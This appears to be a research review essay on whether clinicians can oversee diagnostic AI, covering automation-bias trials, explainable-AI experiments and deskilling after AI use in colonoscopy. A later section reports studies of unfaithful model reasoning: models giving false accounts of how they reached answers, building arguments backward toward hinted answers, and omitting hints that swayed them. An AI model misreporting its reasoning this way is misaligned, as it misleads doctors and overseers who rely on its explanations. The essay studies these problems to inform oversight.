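The results behind this average varied with the task. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when people chose between given options, as in diagnosis, and did better when people created something, such as a text. They also tended to beat both partners when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The break-even formula suggests this is because a stronger AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since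 become better than people at many more tasks.

None of this contradicts the screening studies, which compared AI-assisted radiologists with unaided ones. Much of the recent evidence in favour of combining radiologists with AI rests on the same comparison. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate scans. With AI, their AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916, and both sensitivity and specificity improved. That is a good reason to give the readers AI, but we would also need the AI's score on its own to know whether the readers improve on it.

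Radiologists can have information that a stronger AI lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was better than most of the radiologists, but an ideal combination of its information and theirs was more accurate than the AI alone. The radiologists themselves did not combine the two well.

Results may improve when radiologists read the exams before the software does. The same review describes a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The software then flagged suspicious exams that both had cleared, and another reader made the final decision on those. The programme found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls. Because the software was catching the radiologists' mistakes, this result is not evidence that radiologists can catch the software's mistakes.

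## Whether doctors notice errors in language-model advice

Software that reads mammograms marks a spot or gives a score, but a large language model answers in prose. When a doctor describes a patient with fever and joint pain, the model may list five possible diagnoses, weigh the findings for and against each, and recommend further tests. A doctor who doubts the written diagnosis may not know which sentence is wrong, whereas a radiologist can judge a doubtful mark in seconds by looking at that part of the image.

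### What it costs to check a written diagnosis

Some errors in prose are easy to check. In a trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the AI system stated that a patient had a fever, but the case description gave a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the 100.4 °F threshold for fever. One clinician pointed out the error and needed only the case description to find it.

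Other errors can't be found by checking statements one at a time. According to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a full check requires the doctor to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from the evidence as a whole and suits this patient. Checking a citation is simple, but checking the conclusion can require reading the studies and working out the diagnosis independently, after which the doctor no longer needs the AI's answer. The time and expertise needed to establish whether an answer is right, called its verification cost, can therefore be as great as those needed to solve the case.

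Omissions are even harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that clinicians can spot an omission only by recognizing what is absent. A doctor can still find a tumour on the image if a mammography program fails to mark it, but has to think of a diagnosis that a language model leaves out.

The same review reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians probably do well at this because they took part in the conversation and remember what was said. In a simulation, they took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note. A thorough check without that memory can take far longer. According to Clinical Trials Arena, researchers at UMass Amherst and the company Mendel found that a well-trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the errors in one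 AI-generated summary. In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians working without AI took a median of about nine minutes to solve a whole written case. The documents differ, and a clinic would not ask doctors to label every error, but few doctors have time for a check anywhere near that thorough.

### A trial with planted errors

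The main experiment on wrong advice from a language model is the trial of 44 physicians that Sánchez reviews. Qazi and colleagues ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual medical resources.

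Half of the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups read it, according to NEJM Clinician.

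Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the vignettes that contained errors. And if the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT did as well as the group with unaltered advice, those who did consult it were right on about half of them. Scores also varied much more among physicians with flawed advice (a standard deviation of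 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), which would make sense if they tended either to reject an error and do well or to accept it and do badly.

Every participant in this trial had AI training, so the trial cannot establish Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference to automation bias. Untrained physicians might have done worse, or just as well.

### Whether the trial measured automation bias

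Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A doctor who relies on a misprinted handbook will also prescribe the wrong dose, but not because of any special trust in machines. Automation bias concerns how carefully people check, and the trial measured only the doctors' scores. According to the trial's registry entry, however, a larger gap in scores indicates stronger automation bias.

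The objection seems right about what the gap can prove, because the same gap would appear if the physicians had checked the advice diligently but did not know enough to see the error. Part of the gap also comes from the help that the other group got from sound advice, as in the mammography experiment with planted errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice raised clinicians' scores by 7 to 10 points. If sound advice helped the Pakistani physicians as much, that help would account for roughly a third of their gap on the flawed vignettes.

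Several additions to the trial would separate these explanations:

| Addition | What it would distinguish |
|---|---|
| A group with no AI advice | Harm from wrong advice, and loss of the help that right advice gives |
| A group that gets the same wrong advice from a named colleague | Trust in a machine, and trust in any advice |
| A record of what each physician checked before answering | Accepting advice unchecked, and checking it without seeing the error |
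| A group told to find an error in the advice | Not looking for errors, and not being able to recognize them |

Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice did as much damage when it appeared to come from a radiologist as when it appeared to come from an AI. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, but a follow-up complicates the finding. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which used the same materials but only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. The label can therefore matter, at least when the advice is right. Neither experiment used the fluent prose of a language model. Sánchez considers it plausible that such prose makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

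The choice of remedy depends on whether doctors miss errors because they don't check the advice or because they check it but don't recognize the error. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests whether signals about confidence lead physicians to check the right recommendations. Such signals would do little to help physicians who check but cannot recognize the error.

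### How many errors clinicians find in the text

A physician can reach the right diagnosis without noticing that the advice was wrong, for instance by never reading it. Two other studies measured more directly whether clinicians found the errors.

A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* examined whether junior clinicians could identify hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in medical information written by GPT-4o. The clinicians worked through simulated patient encounters with varying stakes. According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher.

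That last result is the most troubling for oversight, because people who set up human review usually expect reviewers to take more care when more is at stake. The clinicians may not have tried harder, since no real patient was at risk. Or they may have tried harder without success, because fluent text doesn't show which statements need closer checking. Ashoo cautions that the result does not carry over to experienced physicians, who know more and might recognize more of the false statements.

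Qualified doctors did better on a simpler task, but still performed poorly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, but on average they left two thirds of the faulty ones uncorrected. Only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

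Physicians thus caught about a third of the errors, although more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If errors are rarer in practice, physicians have less reason to expect one in any draft. They may also be right to edit quickly, since a tool that drafts routine messages is useful only if checking a draft takes less time than writing one.

### How doctors and models compare now

The errors in the Pakistani trial were artificial, and unaltered advice from the same model would usually have been good. How much a doctor can improve a model's advice depends on their relative diagnostic skill, and models have quickly surpassed doctors. Three studies used the same six unpublished vignettes, adapted from real patients, and similar scoring. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

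| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI, 2023 | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4, 2023 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone, 2023 | 92% |
| Clinicians without AI, winter 2024–25 | 75% |
| Clinicians with AI as a second opinion, winter 2024–25 | 82% |
| Clinicians with AI as a first opinion, winter 2024–25 | 85% |
| The same AI alone, winter 2024–25 | 87% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview alone | 97% |

The first three rows come from the trial by Goh and colleagues, who randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Access made no measurable difference to their scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. The physicians typed their own questions, while the researchers used a carefully developed prompt, so the physicians may have received less useful replies and were not necessarily rejecting good answers. In the Pakistani trial, however, physicians were given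 a ready-made recommendation, which they could adopt if they trusted it.

Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with them on diagnoses. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then compared the two analyses and criticized both. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others gave their own answer first and then revised it. Both groups did better than clinicians without AI, but neither did better than the AI alone.

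Among clinicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. This comparison slightly favors the AI because the baseline is the same clinicians' first answers, and some might have improved on a second look without help.

The o1-preview score comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April. With only six vignettes, the model's lead over the physicians from 2023 could be due to chance. On five cases about how to manage a patient, the model scored 89% and physicians with conventional resources scored 34%, a larger and statistically clear gap. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that this gap can't be clearly attributed to the model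 being better. This kind of scoring may favour whoever lists more options, which models do readily. Everett and colleagues dealt with this by counting only the first three of the seven next steps their system suggested.

The emergency department experiment in the *Science* study is harder to dismiss. Brodeur and colleagues had the o1 model and two experienced physicians each list likely diagnoses for 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital, based on what each patient's record contained at three points in their stay. At triage, when little was known, the model's list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. At admission, the figures were 81.6% for the model and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

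Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. A doctor usually can't tell from the style of such a list that a machine wrote it or, presumably, that it is wrong. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

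### What a weaker judge can contribute

Some developers already want physicians to approve an AI's diagnostic work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system that interviews patients but gives them no individual medical advice. A primary care physician later reviews its output and authorizes the decision. If the AI is the better diagnostician, the physician needs some way to improve on its work.

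The triage results give an idea of how hard that is. The model missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 cases. If its errors were unrelated to those of the better physician, that physician would have been right in about 14 of the 25, but wrong in about 23 of the 51 cases that the model got right. Overruling the model in all of these roughly 37 cases would therefore correct 14 diagnoses and spoil 23. To get more diagnoses right than the model alone, the physician would have to be more than 1.65 times as likely to overrule the model when the physician was right as when the model was.

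In general, if the model is right in a share *p* of cases, the reviewer would be right alone in a share *q*, and their errors are unrelated, the ratio has to exceed

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

The required ratio is the model's odds of being right divided by the reviewer's. At admission, when the physician was nearly as accurate as the model, it was only about 1.2. For a model that is right 95% of the time and a doctor who is right 75% of the time, it is 6.3. The reviewer needs an even higher ratio if the two tend to fail on the same cases.

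A reviewer therefore needs some sense of when their own judgement is good, but does not have to be the better diagnostician. Doctors do seem to have some of this sense. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians were more confident in their diagnoses when those were right, and less confident when they had followed wrong advice. Nobody has shown that this sense is accurate enough to meet a ratio of six.

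Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

Reviewers have the best chance of catching an error when they have information the model lacks. Brodeur and colleagues tested only text, and they note that doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. A doctor who has examined the patient can reject a plausible diagnosis because it does not fit what they observed. That advantage shrinks if an AI conducts the interview and the doctor works mainly from its notes.

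Reviewers might also concentrate on the parts of the task where models are weakest. *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes a study of 21 language models, which did relatively well on final diagnoses but poorly at listing alternatives and handling uncertainty. Brodeur and colleagues found stronger lists of alternatives, but o1-preview was not measurably better than physicians on the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, in a test with only 18 usable cases. Reviewers may therefore gain more from asking what else could be wrong with the patient than from rereading the model's argument for its first choice.

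When a reviewer and a model disagree, it is often hard to establish who was right. Graders in the *Science* study gave the same score only 54% of the time, even though they were scoring lists against a known diagnosis. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research on second opinions among doctors in which it was not always possible to determine objectively which opinion was more accurate.

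A reviewer can also make the model's advice less independent by sharing a diagnosis first. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of 58 cases in which the AI either was or was not given the clinician's answers before it produced its own. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them, despite instructions to disregard them, and in 3% when it was not. A clinician who enters a mistaken diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same mistake back and take it for confirmation.

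## Whether explanations make unfamiliar reasoning checkable

Explainable AI is a group of methods for showing people what a system bases its answers on. The hope is that a radiologist who learned that a COVID-19 classifier had relied on the letter printed on an X-ray would know to ignore its answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

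An explanation makes unfamiliar reasoning checkable only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the system did to reach its answer, and if the reader can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. When explanations meet both conditions, people who see them should accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. If people accept more of both, the explanations have made the AI more persuasive without making it easier to check.

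### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

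Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows how far the predictions moved it:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models pointed to the problem by highlighting features such as low bone density, a sign of age, instead of the lungs. But the clinicians who saw them did only about two points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the uncertainty in the results, the heat maps could have undone almost two thirds of the harm or made it slightly worse. This rules out full protection, though heat maps may still help a useful amount.

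A heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was or why it mattered. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and the message it is meant to convey. When the model is biased, a clinician who understands both learns only that the prediction is worthless. The patient may still have pneumonia, so the clinician has to diagnose the case unaided, and even a perfect reading of the heat maps would at best return accuracy to about 73%.

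Other experiments with image explanations have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a benefit from explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning.

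*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested software that recognizes genetic syndromes from faces. With explanations, participants' confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong. Useful explanations should produce this pattern, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish either effect.

### Written explanations for lay people and doctors

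Written explanations might be easier to use because they give reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared them with other kinds in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). This is the preprint of the skin-diagnosis study that Columbia DBMI describes, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly.

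| What people saw with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The kinds of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing only the prediction, adding a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding one raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so written explanations gave the highest overall accuracy, even though people who saw them were the worst at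 catching the AI's errors.

The written explanations were not faithful, because an image classifier made the diagnosis and a separate language model then wrote reasons to support it. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the language model wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader could see something like this in the mole and take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

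In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name a skin disease from a photograph, and wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. But the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. The lay people started at 70% on an easier task, so theirs could fall much further.

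Xu and colleagues also gave the harder task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. The AI was wrong in two or three of each participant's 12 cases, and someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would get all of those cases wrong about three quarters of the time.

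Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. They gained 8.1 points less with written explanations, but this difference could be due to chance. More encouragingly, the explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. The physicians may have used the text to judge how far to trust the answer, though this did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

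Explanations did the most damage to readers who could not answer the question themselves. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training answered 25 exam-style questions. The researchers gave a third of them correct explanations, a third misleading ones and a third none. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the results:

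| Explanations | Right answers | Average confidence (3-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 |

Both kinds of explanation made students more confident without making them more accurate. With misleading explanations, students were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they could no longer rely on their own doubts to know when to seek help.

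Students given misleading explanations chose the particular wrong option the text promoted on about 64% of all questions, compared with about 20% among students without explanations. Oddly, correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two points. The correct explanations may have been less direct about which option to choose, in which case the trial doesn't show that falsehoods are inherently more persuasive. Without help, the students were also close to guessing, and every explanation was either entirely right or entirely wrong. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that the students worked without supervision that might have helped them question the text.

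### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 101 American radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist received 20 real cases with scans. One group received no advice, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, in one of three formats.

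| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

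Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. Language models often become more accurate when they write out intermediate steps, and here GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right than it did with the plain format. That could account for as much as five of the 7.2 points that separated the two groups of radiologists. When the researchers considered only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where the advice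 mattered most, and a separate analysis adjusting for the quality of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people detect errors.

The high figure for the list of five is a reason to be cautious about such lists, which doctors also use themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of a disease missing from it.

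### A correct answer with a false account of the method

A language model's account of how it reached an answer can be false even when the answer is right. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying internal patterns that stood for particular concepts, then altering them to see whether the answer changed. For example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model produced "Sacramento", so it had evidently used the state as an intermediate step.

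When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found two computations running in parallel. One estimated roughly how large the total was, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. Combining them gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

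The false account does no harm here because anyone can use the school method to confirm that the answer is 95. An explanation can be a good argument for an answer without accurately describing how the system reached it. Most diagnoses can't be checked as conclusively. A doctor who finds the stated reasons plausible may still want to know whether the model used them, since it might rely on something different for the next patient.

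Another of Anthropic's examples is closer to what could go wrong in a clinic. The researchers gave the model a calculation it could not easily do and a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards, producing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis might likewise receive an argument constructed to support it, which would look the same as an honest one.

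Tracing the computation could expose such an argument, but doctors can't do this for each patient. Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### How often models disclose what influenced them

Researchers can test faithfulness on a larger scale by adding hints to questions. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

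In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's type and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so larger models will not necessarily be more faithful.

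Doctors may see less than these rates suggest if they read only the final answer. Many models write working notes first, and a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the notes but only 28.6% of the final answers.

The exact percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint it did not use.

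That is a fair objection to treating the rates as a measure of honesty, but an omission matters to an overseer even if every stated step is genuine. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a faithful account must contain steps that really affected the conclusion and disclose every factor that was critical to it. A doctor who wants to know whether a model is only repeating their own suspicion needs to know the factor that was left out.

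Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a user who asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson, and its reasoning gave no sign that it was overriding the request. The researchers also found that tools for examining a model's internal workings did not lead to better explanations of its behaviour than reading the transcript alone.

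*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's stated reasoning can be complete and correct without being what produced the answer. Reading the reasoning more carefully will not reveal whether it is faithful. To find out, someone has to change the case and see whether the answer changes with it. If a model attributes its diagnosis to a rash, for instance, removing the rash from the description should make the model less likely to give that diagnosis.

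### Teaching experts what a machine has learned

Overseers might not need an explanation for every case if they could learn to recognize what the machine recognizes. Two research groups have taught experts in this way, one in chess and one in ophthalmology.

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the moves it preferred from weaker ones it had considered. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions.

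The grandmasters learned from examples, without a written explanation of each idea. They were also among the few people who know enough about chess to see what the examples had in common. There were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. A more basic limitation for oversight is that the experiment counted AlphaZero's own move as the correct solution, so it showed that experts can learn to agree with a stronger system, but not that they can tell when it is wrong.

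The ophthalmology study had an independent standard, since the researchers knew each patient's sex. Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained a network in 2023 to tell men's retinal photographs from women's. They examined images showing what had influenced the network and wrote down 14 possible differences between the sexes. Nine of these held up in a second set of photographs, and five of the nine in a third. For example, the blood vessels in men's eyes were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

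The team then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or non-experts, but afterwards they improved substantially. In the earlier online quiz by Dieck and colleagues, which taught only the angle between certain vessels, people scored 54%.

The researchers could do this because they had many photographs with known answers, which let them discard wrong ideas. They rejected nine of the 14 differences they had proposed after looking at the images. A clinician who looks at a heat map for a single patient forms the same kind of idea but has no way to test it. The work also required a trained network, three sets of photographs and many hours of experts' time to learn about one trait that hospitals already record.

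Delavari's team confirmed that the five differences exist in people's eyes, but did not show that the network used them. This hardly matters for teaching, because the ophthalmologists learned a way to judge the photographs for themselves. They could then challenge the network without knowing how it worked, but only on photographs where those five features gave the right answer and the network did not.

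## Whether clinicians lose skill after using AI

A clinician who can judge a case alone has the best chance of catching an AI's mistake, so it matters whether regular use of AI weakens that ability. Clinicians who rely on AI might lose a skill they once had, which is called deskilling. Or they might keep the skill but make less effort when they work unaided, because they are used to having help. Trainees who always have AI during their training might never acquire the skill, which is called never-skilling. All three would lower unaided performance, but a clinician who is only making less effort could recover almost immediately.

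### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for marking suspected polyps (growths on the bowel wall, including adenomas). The centres were in a trial that turned the software on automatically on some days and off on others, so their doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

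The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 endoscopists, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In the three months before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

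The fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5 (the 95% confidence interval). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. The missed adenomas were probably not the most dangerous ones, since the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The endoscopists also found six cancers before and eight after, though these numbers are too small to rule out a real loss.

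### Other explanations for the fall

This was a non-randomized before-and-after comparison, with no control centres that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection.

Workload rose during the study, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The true increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Endoscopists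 tend to find more adenomas when they withdraw the instrument slowly, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times, so they could not tell whether these doctors had sped up.

The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks the adjustment probably did not remove all of the difference between the two groups of patients.

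Detection fell at all four centres, and it fell most at the two that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues note that these larger falls could be regression to the mean, since those two centres may have started high partly by luck. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because detection also fell at the two centres that had started with low rates.

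When the software was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without AI but fewer than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. A randomized trial of the same software had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised 28.4% to about 34%. So whatever lowered detection on days without AI seems to have affected the AI days too. A heavier workload or healthier patients would have this effect, but so would a loss of skill or attention, since the endoscopist still has to steer the camera and search the bowel when the software is on.

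Budzyń and colleagues add that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided groups in randomized trials of this software may have done worse than doctors with no such exposure would have. That would make the AI look more useful than it is. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial's unaided group had been using AI.

### Detection after AI was withdrawn

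A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such fall. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory confirmation. They classed endoscopists as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study.

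| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% interval) | Approximate change the interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 5 points lower to 2 points higher |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) | 5 points lower to 7 points higher |

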